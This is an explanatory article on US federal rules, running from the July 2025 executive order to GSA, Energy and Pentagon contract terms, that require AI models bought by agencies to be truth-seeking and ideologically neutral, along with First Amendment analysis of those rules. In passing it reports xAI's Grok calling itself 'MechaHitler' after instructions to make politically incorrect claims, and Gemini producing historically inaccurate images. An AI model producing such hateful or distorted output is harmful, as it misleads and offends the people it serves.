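# Government purchasing rules on the political behavior of AI models: whose speech they govern, what they can require and how compliance is tested

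## The federal rules on political neutrality in AI models, July 2025 to October 2026

Since July 2025, the United States government has told its agencies to buy only large language models that meet two conditions, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast collections of text that answers requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. President Donald Trump set the two conditions, called the Unbiased AI Principles, in Executive Order 14319. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued instructions for carrying out the order in December 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through, then wrote three versions of a contract clause, and the Energy Department and the Pentagon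 issued language of their own.

These rules bind the federal agencies that buy AI models, and developers remain free to sell the public any model they like. Trump wrote in the order that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market. One view is that the government is choosing its own tools and message, as any customer or speaker may. Critics answer that it is penalizing companies for a viewpoint, and some contracting specialists doubt that neutrality can work as a contract term at all.

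The argument uses three terms from constitutional law. Government speech is expression that counts as the government's own, and the government may choose its viewpoint. Viewpoint discrimination occurs when the government treats private speech differently because of the opinion expressed, which the First Amendment nearly always forbids. An unconstitutional condition is a requirement to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a government benefit.

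### What an agency does when it buys a model

The vendor that signs a contract with an agency is often a different company from the developer that trained the model. OMB director Russell Vought wrote in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the memorandum that carries out the order, that resellers and other intermediaries commonly stand between agencies and developers, and that software firms regularly build models into larger products. The vendor may therefore know little about how the model came to answer as it does.

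Purchases follow a fairly fixed sequence, which the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, describes in detail. The office that wants the tool describes the intended use and assesses its likely effects. A contracting officer then publishes a solicitation, which lists the performance the agency expects and the documents vendors must provide. Officials compare the offers and award a contract, the department tests the system before staff rely on it, and monitoring continues until the contract ends. The neutrality rules first appear in the solicitation and remain in the contract.

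An agency usually buys access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, from which it picks up facts, styles and slants. Post-training then uses chosen examples and ratings of the model's answers to shape how it answers, refuses and hedges. The weights are the billions of numbers that store the results of all this training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and whoever runs the service can rewrite it without retraining the model. A reseller may control only the systemprompt, which matters when a contract makes the reseller responsible for the whole model.

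### The executive order

Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It allows agency heads to buy only LLMs built according to the two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to give truthful answers to factual questions, to put objectivity, historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and to admit when the reliable evidence has gaps or points in different directions.

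The neutrality principle has one sentence about the product and one about the developer's conduct. The first requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not skew their responses toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under the second, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

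DEI is the only dogma the order names, and Trump defined it broadly. His definition covers the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, discrimination on either ground, and the "incorporation" of ideas such as critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. It groups distorting a fact with drawing on a contested academic concept, though these are quite different things for a model to do. Trump gave three examples of the problem: a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, and a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three concern pictures, but the order's binding terms cover only models that produce natural-language responses.

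Later texts handle the exception for users differently. Its first half allows a model to express a judgment the user asks for, such as by writing a speech in favor of gun control. The second half, which covers judgments "readily accessible" to the user, is harder to interpret. It most likely means that a developer may keep an ideological judgment in the model as long as users can easily find out about it. Another passage of the White House order supports this reading, since it directs the OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgments through the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. On this reading, the ban on encoded judgments comes close to a labeling rule. But the sentence about "neutral, nonpartisan tools" has no such exception, and a model with an openly declared slant would still have trouble satisfying it.

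The order also required each agency to write the principles into its LLM contracts and to charge a vendor for the cost of removing its model if the agency ends the contract over a breach the vendor failed to fix. Agencies were to add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. An executive order of this kind instructs officials, so a vendor has no obligations under it until it signs a contract containing the terms.

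### The OMB memorandum

Trump gave the OMB 120 days to issue guidance. Vought signed memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The memorandum repeats both principles and the exception almost word for word. Its one cut is the phrase "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas."

OMB's omission of DEI has little legal force, since a memorandum cannot amend a presidential order. Its practical effect is larger because contracting staff work from the guidance they are given. When the Department of Energy restated the neutrality principle for its own officers five months later, it also left out DEI.

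The memorandum's rules apply to any LLM that an executive department, a military department, an independent agency or a wholly owned government corporation procures, however the agency then deploys or modifies it. They do not cover AI that contractors use for their own administrative work. Agencies must consider whether to apply the requirements to models they build themselves and to AI other than LLMs. Vought asked them to use the guidance "where practicable" when they buy image or voice generators, so it partly covers the order's examples about images.

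National security systems, which agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work, are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The mandatory terms also do not cover models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source license, because there is no seller to agree to them. Agencies should still check such a model against the principles before using it.

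For everything else, the memorandum relies on paperwork. In every solicitation for an LLM, the agency must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, meaning the developer's summary of training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do.

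Large developers already publish most of this for ordinary customers. Only the complaint channel has anything directly to do with politics.

A longer list is available to an agency that decides its planned use calls for more. Vought suggested that models facing the public may be such a case. The additional requests fall under four headings:

- Training and configuration. The agency can ask what the developer did to keep answers factual, how the system prompt handles incomplete, contradictory or debatable information, and what kinds of output the filters block. It can also ask about red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers), about any training outside the United States, and about changes that the developer made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one.
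- Evaluations. Here belong the vendor's own tests for bias, with their methods. Vought's example is the paired-prompt test, which makes the same request from two opposing political sides and compares the answers. Benchmark scores on ambiguous as against straightforward questions also count.
- Controls for the customer, including system instructions that the agency can add, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite its sources.
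- Changes by intermediaries. A vendor that did not develop the model discloses any filters, prompts or further training that it has added.

The item on other governments' rules covers governments "other than the U.S. Federal Government," which could include U.S. states such as California as well as China or the European Union. A developer that had adjusted its model to satisfy a state's AI law would have to disclose that on request.

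Vought discouraged agencies from demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data, and acknowledged that a vendor far removed from the original developer will have less information to provide. Under the memorandum, agencies should also mark the disclosure requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, which gives them stronger grounds to terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Not every purchase raises political questions. Vought noted that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

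Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its date, unless the OMB director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date.

### GSA's three versions of a clause

Other agencies order through GSA's contracts, above all the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of pre-negotiated offers, so a clause in those contracts applies to many purchases at once. GSA published its first full draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. Most of the draft's nine pages cover who owns the data officials type into a model, where that data may go and who may look at it. The Unbiased AI Principles take up part of one paragraph near the end.

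That paragraph departed from the OMB's wording in several ways. It restored DEI, spelled out as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", as the example of a prohibited dogma. It also dropped the exception for users. The order and the memorandum allow judgments that a user prompts or can readily see, but the March sentence forbids the contractor to encode partisan or ideological judgments in the system's outputs, without that exception. The clause would have given no protection to a contractor that disclosed its full system prompt, as the order invites vendors to do. The draft also covered AI systems of every kind, while the order covers only LLMs.

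GSA required less effort, though. The contractor had to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the system followed the principles, a phrase the draft did not define. Another passage, outside the neutrality paragraph, prohibited the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's own discretionary policies.

Industry objected mainly to the draft's breadth and its ban on foreign components, and GSA postponed the clause. On June 17, 2026, GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August 3 and left open whether GSA would follow it with a formal rule or something quicker.

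The revision narrowed the clause to LLMs that process government data. It again dropped the reference to DEI, replacing it with what Washington Technology's *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) described as a more general prohibition on "ideological dogmas". It was otherwise the strictest of the three versions on neutrality. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) notes that GSA had deleted the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor would have to "ensure" compliance. The contractor could no longer excuse a slanted model by pointing to its supplier's ordinary commercial practice.

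According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the June draft also specified that contractors were not to "introduce or embed" partisan judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning (a form of post-training), system prompts, other configuration, or the reference documents that a system retrieves and gives to the model with a question. The duty would have extended well beyond the developer, since an integrator that wrote the system prompt and chose the reference documents would have been directly answerable for both, even if it never changed the model's weights.

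Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft kept the March rule against refusals. Jenner & Block reports that it was removed, while Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed largely unchanged. The difference would have mattered to a contractor whose model declines certain political requests.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. One of them, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), objected that most contractors only use or integrate models that other companies built, so they cannot guarantee those models' neutrality.

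GSA issued the third version at the end of September as a class deviation, an authorized departure from the agency's own procurement regulation that officials can use before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

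Here GSA removed nearly all of the neutrality rule, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and the list of principles. The remaining duty is to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions and acknowledges uncertainty. This keeps most of the order's truth-seeking principle but weakens the obligation, and GSA also shortened the order's "historical accuracy" to "accuracy".

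The clause no longer sets out the "unbiased AI principles", but other parts of it still deal with politics. *'Hallelujah'* (Will 2026) reports that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to those principles when the government requests them. A vendor therefore has to look up the principles in the order or the OMB memorandum to document how it tests for compliance. The government also keeps the right to assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", another phrase without an obvious boundary. Contractors have seven days to give notice of a material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs.

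The October text also changed which products the clause covers. In *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein explains that the clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an agent or a similar product in which the LLM is a material feature, and when government data goes into or comes out of the model. It now covers document and productivity tools that contain an LLM. The June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, so the October text may well cover some office software that the June draft would not have. The clause generally does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

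### Energy and the Pentagon write their own terms

Other departments acted without waiting for GSA. The Department of Energy issued its letter on May 8, 2026, effective immediately, and attached a ready-made clause titled "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles". It applies when AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. It excludes a very large part of the department's work: national security systems and, for now, the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories.

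Under the Energy clause's definition of neutrality, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". The model may give a particular perspective if a user explicitly requests it, but the contractor must ensure that default responses neither promote nor disadvantage any viewpoint.

Energy's clause sets a different test from the order's. Suppose a model leans left on tax questions because its training text did, and the developer didn't intend it. The order forbids developers to encode judgments intentionally, which this developer hasn't done, though a determined official could still argue that the model is not a "neutral" tool. Under Energy's clause, the lean is a problem regardless of intent. The letter's glossary, however, repeats the order's definition, including the word "intentionally", so Energy's contracting officers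 have two definitions of neutrality in one document.

Energy also asks for more evidence than the OMB's minimum. Contractors must run and update tests for ideological bias, including paired prompts where feasible, and recheck compliance every year unless the government sets another schedule. On request, they must describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behavior. Vought had put these items on the longer, optional list. The duties also apply to subcontractors at every tier, and the contractor must correct, at its own expense, any material bias the government identifies.

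The Pentagon acted last, on October 20, 2026, when John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders a memorandum with three attachments. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the first as a form on which the office that needs the tool selects the transparency requirements for that purchase. The second is solicitation text that tells vendors which documents to provide, and the third is contract language for the statement of work. Tenaglia said that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory but that the military services and defense agencies can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Two Pentagon offices could therefore buy the same model on somewhat different terms. The OMB's exemption for national security systems still stands, so the mandate applies chiefly to the department's other purchases.

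### What applies now

Five of the seven texts are in force. The other two, both GSA drafts, never took effect, but they are the best record of what the agency considered and dropped.

| Text | Rule on ideology | Duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No "dogmas such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them | Agencies may buy only models developed in line with the principles | In force |
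| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | The same, without the DEI example | Agencies must put compliance terms in new LLM contracts | In force until December 11, 2027, unless extended |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | DEI named; no exception for users | Contractor makes "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | Never took effect |
| Energy clause, May 2026 | Default answers may not favor or disfavor any party, ideology or viewpoint | Contractor must "ensure" it | In force |
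| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ideological dogmas" in general; ways of embedding judgments listed | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | Never took effect |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | No ban on partisan judgments; principles survive in documentation duties | "Reasonable efforts" toward factual answers | In force since October 19 |
| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | The order's principles, in adaptable language | Compliance mandatory, wording flexible | In force |

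The order still requires every agency to include contract terms that make an LLM comply with both principles, but GSA's current clause contains no duty of neutrality. An agency that buys a model through GSA without adding a neutrality term would struggle to show that its contract covers that half of the order, so adding one would be safer. Energy and the Pentagon have language that could be used for this. A vendor that sells one model to several agencies may therefore have to make reasonable efforts at factual accuracy under one contract and unconditionally guarantee even-handed default answers under another.

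The October clause alone does not show that the administration has given up on neutrality. GSA softened its text after two rounds of criticism, and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is. But one day after GSA's softer clause took effect, the Pentagon issued its templates, which include a reminder that compliance is mandatory.

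Little has changed since. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in a November 6, 2026 update. On November 27, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the October text as current, with formal rulemaking to follow. That rulemaking will include another round of public comment, but GSA has announced no dates for it. GSA can rescind the deviation at any time until the rulemaking is finished.

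## The case that the government is only choosing its own tools and its own message

Defenders of the Energy Department's strict guarantee and GSA's softer clause make the same two arguments. The first is that the government is a customer, and a customer may refuse a tool that gives slanted answers. The second is that the government is also a speaker, so an agency that answers the public through a model may decide what the model says on its behalf. Defenders often treat these as one argument, but they have different legal bases, and each fits some uses of a model much better than others.

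### The administration's reasons

In the White House order, Trump argued mostly as a buyer. He wrote that ideological agendas distort a model's output, and that agencies have an "obligation" not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to such agendas. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), adds that agencies give Americans information and services, and that the administration wants to protect the integrity of both. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told reporters that the contract language would hold models to a standard of accuracy and truthfulness, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*.

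The administration's main example is from 2024, when users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of George Washington or of Nazi soldiers got racially diverse ones. Trump's order describes such images without naming Google, and blames training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein gave a different cause nine days after the signing, in the podcast discussion *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). He blamed a clumsy system prompt that in effect told Gemini to make everything diverse. This is good news for a buyer, because a system prompt is far easier to change than a model's training.

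Soon after the episode, Rozenshtein and two other law professors, James Grimmelmann and Blake Reid, argued that Gemini's fault was that it served its users badly, and that its lack of neutrality was irrelevant. Their argument helps the government's defenders, because an agency that needs a picture of the first president for a school leaflet can reject such a tool without having any opinion about DEI. Renée DiResta, who studies online platforms at Georgetown, described a similar case from the other political side. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after the company had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. An agency could also reject that configuration because it would serve users badly.

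Rozenshtein argues that officials may legally take sides when they speak for the government because voters elected them to do so. He thinks it follows that an agency buying for its own use may choose among products based on the views they express. Because the order covers only what agencies buy, a company could sell the public what he calls a "WokeGPT" and supply a different model to the government. *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his written conclusion that the order is "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable, if imperfectly worded.

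The OMB's guidance fits this account. Vought's memorandum excludes both agency actions that set law or policy for the use of AI outside government and the development of testing standards for the general public.

Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar legal conclusion. They thought a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely because neither the order nor the administration's wider AI Action Plan directly regulates how companies build or use models. They worried more about state laws, such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, because those bind private developers whether or not they sell to the government. But Purnell and Thierer also had reservations about the order. They called neutrality a worthy goal that does not translate into concrete, easily enforced policy, and warned that letting federal officials decide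 what counts as ideological bias could set a dangerous precedent, even if the decision affects only contracts.

### The cases behind the argument

Hudson points out in *What is the government speech doctrine?* that it can be hard to tell whether the government is advancing its own message or interfering with private speech. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022), Justice Stephen Breyer explained why the government may choose its own message. Boston could not easily congratulate the Red Sox on a win if it also had to pass on the views of disappointed Yankees fans. He wrote that when the government speaks, elections are the main check on what it says.

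Rozenshtein relies chiefly on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). The federal Title X program paid private clinics for family planning, and its regulations barred the funded projects from counseling patients about abortion as a method of family planning or referring them for one. The challengers called this viewpoint discrimination because the same rules required clinics to give out information that promoted continuing a pregnancy. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that the government may fund one activity without funding a competing one. The majority gave the example of the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress had set up to encourage democratic principles abroad without having to fund the promotion of communism or fascism as well.

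The ruling also depended on the clinics remaining free to perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights through separate programs with other money. The majority contrasted this with an earlier law, which the Court had struck down, that barred public broadcasters from editorializing at all if they took any federal grant. So the government may set the limits of the project it pays for, but it has much less power over what the recipient says elsewhere.

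For an AI vendor, the project is the model that the agency uses, and the vendor's other products are the separate programs. Rozenshtein thinks a vendor could keep the two separate cheaply by giving each customer a different system prompt. He concedes that if federal terms reshaped the models that everyone uses, a company could make a First Amendment argument based on the order's effects.

*Rust* is still an imperfect match for rules on buying AI models, because it concerned subsidies for services to patients and the majority wrote more about the scope of a program than about who was speaking. The Court also declined to say that federal money always justifies federal control of speech, and it named universities as one place where the government has less of that power.

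A vendor might object that "truth-seeking" and "neutral" are too vague to enforce. Defenders of the rules answer with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). Congress had told the Endowment to judge grant applications on artistic merit while taking into account "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs. Four performance artists and an arts association challenged the clause, and eight justices upheld it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor conceded that the wording was opaque and could raise serious problems in a criminal statute or a regulation. But the Court held that imprecision does less harm when the government acts as a patron rather than as a sovereign. Otherwise, every public scholarship for "excellence" would be in doubt. "Neutral" is probably no vaguer than "decency", so a vendor that lost a bid over it would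 have trouble challenging the rule for vagueness alone. A vendor that has already signed a contract has more at stake than an artist denied a grant, since it may have to pay for removing its model.

The order differs from the arts clause in ways that mattered to O'Connor. Congress only asked the Endowment to consider decency, while Trump told agencies to buy only compliant models. O'Connor also counted it in the clause's favor that it was a bipartisan compromise that did not bar any particular opinion, whereas Trump's order opens with an attack on one ideology. She said that the Court would face "a different case" if officials used subsidies to penalize disfavored views.

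Vagueness helped the arts clause. The artists had argued that hardly any two Americans could agree on what the criteria meant, and O'Connor took this as a sign that Congress hadn't aimed the criteria at any particular view. By that reasoning, the OMB improved the government's legal position when it cut "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle.

Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed. He wrote that a hiring preference for people with "Republican-party values" would be discriminatory even if people argued about what those values were. He thought the decency clause plainly discriminated by viewpoint but was constitutional because refusing to pay for speech doesn't abridge it. The order is easy to defend on Scalia's theory, including its language on DEI, but only Justice Clarence Thomas joined his opinion.

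*Rust* and *Finley* are about funding. When an agency puts a company's model on its website, the closer precedents are the cases on monuments and license plates, in which the government adopted private material as its own. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Court held that permanent monuments in a public park were the city's speech even though private donors had paid for them. The city had always chosen which monuments to accept, and it usually took ownership of them. In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), Texas had rejected a specialty license plate showing the Confederate flag. The Court treated specialty plates as the state's speech, partly because a state board reviewed every proposed design and had rejected at least a dozen.

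Boston lost in *Shurtleff* because it had not controlled the messages on the flags flown outside City Hall. The city let private groups raise flags of their choice there, and between 2005 and 2017 it approved 284 ceremonies without a recorded refusal. Then it turned away a group that wanted to fly a Christian flag. Justice Breyer considered three kinds of evidence: the history of the form of expression, whom the public would take to be speaking, and how far the government had shaped or controlled the message. History favored Boston, since governments have long used flags to express themselves. The evidence of public perception was inconclusive. The city's lack of control decided the case, since the employee who handled applications had never asked to see a flag before a ceremony. The flags were therefore private speech, and Boston had discriminated against a religious viewpoint. Breyer added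 that courts should not apply these factors mechanically.

### A website chatbot and a drafting assistant

Suppose the Social Security Administration puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits. Agencies have answered such questions for decades by leaflet, letter and telephone, so history supports the government's case. Public perception also supports it, since a visitor who sees the agency's name above the answer will take it as official.

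The agency's control over the message is less clear. The agency picks the model, and it can add its own standing instructions and choose the documents the model consults. But no official reads each answer before it goes out, whereas the Texas board reviewed every plate. Still, the agency would give detailed directions about content, which Boston never did. A court would probably treat answers about benefits as the agency's speech.

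The result could change if the agency put its seal on a general-purpose chatbot and let visitors ask for anything. Under the order's exception for users, a visitor could request a speech in favor of gun control and get one. The visitor would supply the point of view, the company's model would supply the words, and the agency would contribute little besides the web page. This looks much more like Boston's flagpole. The agency could strengthen its position by publishing a policy and limiting the chatbot to agency business. Breyer made a similar suggestion to Boston, pointing to San Jose, whose written policy lists the flags that express the city's official sentiments.

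The same agency might also give its staff an assistant for drafting letters and memos. Once an official signs a letter, it is government speech, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. An unsigned draft is harder to classify. The assistant most resembles earlier tools such as reference books and word processors, which nobody thinks of as official statements. Treating every discarded paragraph as the government's message would stretch the doctrine a long way, because the public never sees the draft and the agency's control consists mostly of an employee deciding what to keep.

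The customer argument is stronger for purely internal tools. An official who asks for a summary of the research on policing needs one that doesn't leave out half of the findings, and may not notice if it does. The agency has that interest even if nobody outside it sees the summary. But defenders lack a precedent that fits. Rozenshtein treats the freedom to choose tools as a corollary of the freedom to speak, and relies on a case about grants to clinics. The defense therefore rests on common sense and an analogy, both fairly strong, rather than on a ruling about buying software for its views.

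### Where the argument strains

In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court refused to let the government treat private speech as its own. Federal law had allowed the Patent and Trademark Office to reject trademarks that disparaged people, and the government argued that registering a trademark turned it into government speech. The Court disagreed because the office, although it had to approve each mark, registered all kinds and did not shape their content.

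Justice Samuel Alito argued the point in *Shurtleff*, in an opinion that two other justices joined. If registering a trademark made it government speech, he wrote, registering a book's copyright would presumably do the same. He also objected to treating control as proof that the government is speaking, because censors exercise control too. For more than a century, British law required the Lord Chamberlain to license new plays, and nobody would say that the plays he approved became the Crown's own speech. An official who checks a finished commercial model against a list of principles is acting somewhat like a trademark examiner or the Lord Chamberlain.

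Defenders can reply that a trademark examiner never uses the trademark, whereas an agency pays for the model, uses it and answers for the results, much as Pleasant Grove took ownership of its monuments. A company that lost its trademark registration also lost a legal benefit that only the government could give, while a rejected AI vendor loses one customer, though a very large one. This reply is strong for the answers that an agency's own chatbot gives, but much weaker for the underlying model, which the company also sells to the public and which nobody regards as a federal publication.

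Some of the order's supporters have made it harder to defend. Breyer's inquiry depends on whether the government means to speak for itself or to regulate private expression. A July 2025 City Journal essay by a writer who helped Sacks define "woke AI" begins with a position that fits the defense: companies may choose any ideology they like, and Washington will buy only neutral software. But the writer then describes contracts as leverage, saying that because the government is often the largest customer of big technology firms, its requirements will "profoundly influence" the future of AI. The writer also credits Trump with having shifted the industry's direction. At the signing, Trump urged all American companies to join in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, Axios reported.

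The government can argue that every large customer influences its suppliers, and that urging companies to do something is different from making them do it. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, also notes that the government may send a message through its spending, but still expects the order to have First Amendment implications. Purnell and Thierer doubted that the order would alter the course of the market, but also wrote that the administration appeared to be forcing an ideological shift onto the industry. Those two claims are hard to reconcile. Rozenshtein's confidence depends partly on setting aside the order's preamble, which he regards as culture-war rhetoric with little connection to the binding sections, but a judge looking for the government's purpose might take the preamble into account.

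Neutrality is also an odd message for the government to claim as its own, because the government speech doctrine lets it take sides and Trump's rule bars models from doing so. One answer is that, as Breyer wrote in his opinion, the First Amendment does not prevent the government from declining to express a view. An agency that keeps party politics out of its public answers is choosing how to address citizens.

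Rozenshtein goes further and argues that strict neutrality does not exist, because models learn from human writing and pick up a worldview along with the facts. He thinks developers can instead build a model that is tolerant and open to a wide range of opinions. That is itself a liberal value, and he finds it reasonable for a liberal democracy to want it in its software. The City Journal writer agrees that every developer has to select some set of values. This view gives the government a message with real content, but its defenders can no longer say that the rule favors no viewpoint. They have to argue that the government is entitled to favor one.

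The order lets vendors disclose ideological judgments instead of removing them, which doesn't fit the message theory. A government that cared about its own message would hardly accept a slanted model because its slant was documented. The option makes good sense as a rule for an informed buyer, and Rozenshtein defends it that way. He also doubts that a vendor could object to the disclosure as compelled speech, because courts let the government require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, such as food ingredients, and he thinks a system prompt qualifies. He was discussing the order as it stood in the summer of 2025. Energy's later clause, with its guarantee of even-handed default answers, leaves less room for this defense.

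An administration with the opposite politics could also use the government-speech argument. Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one" among the biases at issue, and Purnell and Thierer warned that the definition of bias would change with each administration. If Trump may exclude DEI because an agency can choose its own message, a later president may require models to apply the concepts that Trump's order condemns, and a vendor that objected would face the same precedents.

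## The case that the contract penalizes a viewpoint

Most of the order's critics accept that an agency may be selective about the software it buys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, conceded that the First Amendment lets the government limit its purchases to services that reflect its own views. But it argues that officials are not allowed to use their buying power to influence what the public gets. Other critics add that the administration is screening for one political side's ideas, under a standard so vague that no vendor can know in advance what will fail.

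### Ideas from one side

The concepts that Trump's order lists under DEI, from critical race theory to "transgenderism", all come from one side of politics. Oremus reported in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (2025) that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, had concluded that the order is not neutral. He suspected that officials would treat any information about transgender care as "woke", which he called a point of view in itself.

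The binding text is a little more even-handed than Jain suggests. Trump put the list in the order's statement of purpose, while the rule covers "ideological dogmas such as DEI" and partisan judgments of any kind. An official could use the rule to reject a model that its developer had trained to flatter the president. But the order doesn't define DEI anywhere else, so an official deciding what the term covers will go back to the list.

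Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, asked in *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train* whether the government would ban xAI's Grok, which had just won a Pentagon agreement. If not, he argued, the order discriminates by viewpoint. Senator Markey (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat, drew a similar comparison in letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, citing a post in which Grok wrote that xAI had tried to train it "to appeal to the right".

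A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, and the Pentagon chose Grok before Trump signed the order. Lemley's test requires two actual decisions under the principles, one rejecting a left-leaning model and one accepting a model that leans comparably to the right. No agency is known to have rejected any model on these grounds, so critics have to argue from the text and from what officials have said about it.

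GSA's March 2026 draft copied the phrase about dogmas and spelled out DEI. Four advocacy groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), argued that the draft contradicts itself because a company cannot both be unbiased and treat a named viewpoint as disfavored. That is true if officials expect a model to play down ideas associated with DEI. If they only expect it not to favor those ideas, a vendor can meet both requirements by treating systemic racism like any other contested concept. GSA did not specify in the draft which it intended.

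### Speech rights that contractors keep

Nobody has a right to a federal contract, but the government may not take one away for a reason that violates the Constitution. In two 1996 cases, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their political speech or associations. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a Kansas county board ended the contract of a trash hauler who had criticized the board for years. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, an Illinois town dropped a towing company from its call list after the owner refused to give to the mayor's campaign and backed an opponent.

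These precedents would help an AI company that lost a contract because its chief executive had criticized the president, but they help much less with the model's answers. Umbehr's opinions had nothing to do with how well he collected trash for Wabaunsee County, whereas an agency that buys a language model is buying its answers. Justice O'Connor also limited *Umbehr* to existing business relationships. She left open whether bidders for new contracts could bring the same claim, and much of the effect of the Unbiased AI Principles comes at the bidding stage.

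### Speech outside the contract

The critics' best precedent is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected because they worked with prostitutes and did not want to alienate them. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may attach conditions that define the program it is paying for, but may not use the money to control speech outside the program. He reasoned that a group cannot profess a belief while it spends federal money and disown it the rest of the time, so the condition also controlled what groups said outside the program.

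Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", because the government can always describe a program so that it includes the condition. But a term that covers only the delivered product seems to define the program, since the developer can still sell a more opinionated model to everyone else. Jain himself allowed that the administration has some latitude to set standards for what it buys, as long as the limits on speech relate to the purpose of the purchase.

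The order's wording goes further than that, because it also governs how a company develops its model, and a company usually makes one model for all its customers. A company can cheaply write a separate system prompt for the government, but training a separate model would be expensive. A term that a vendor can meet with a system prompt therefore resembles the clinic rules in *Rust*, while one that requires retraining its main model is closer to the policy that Roberts rejected.

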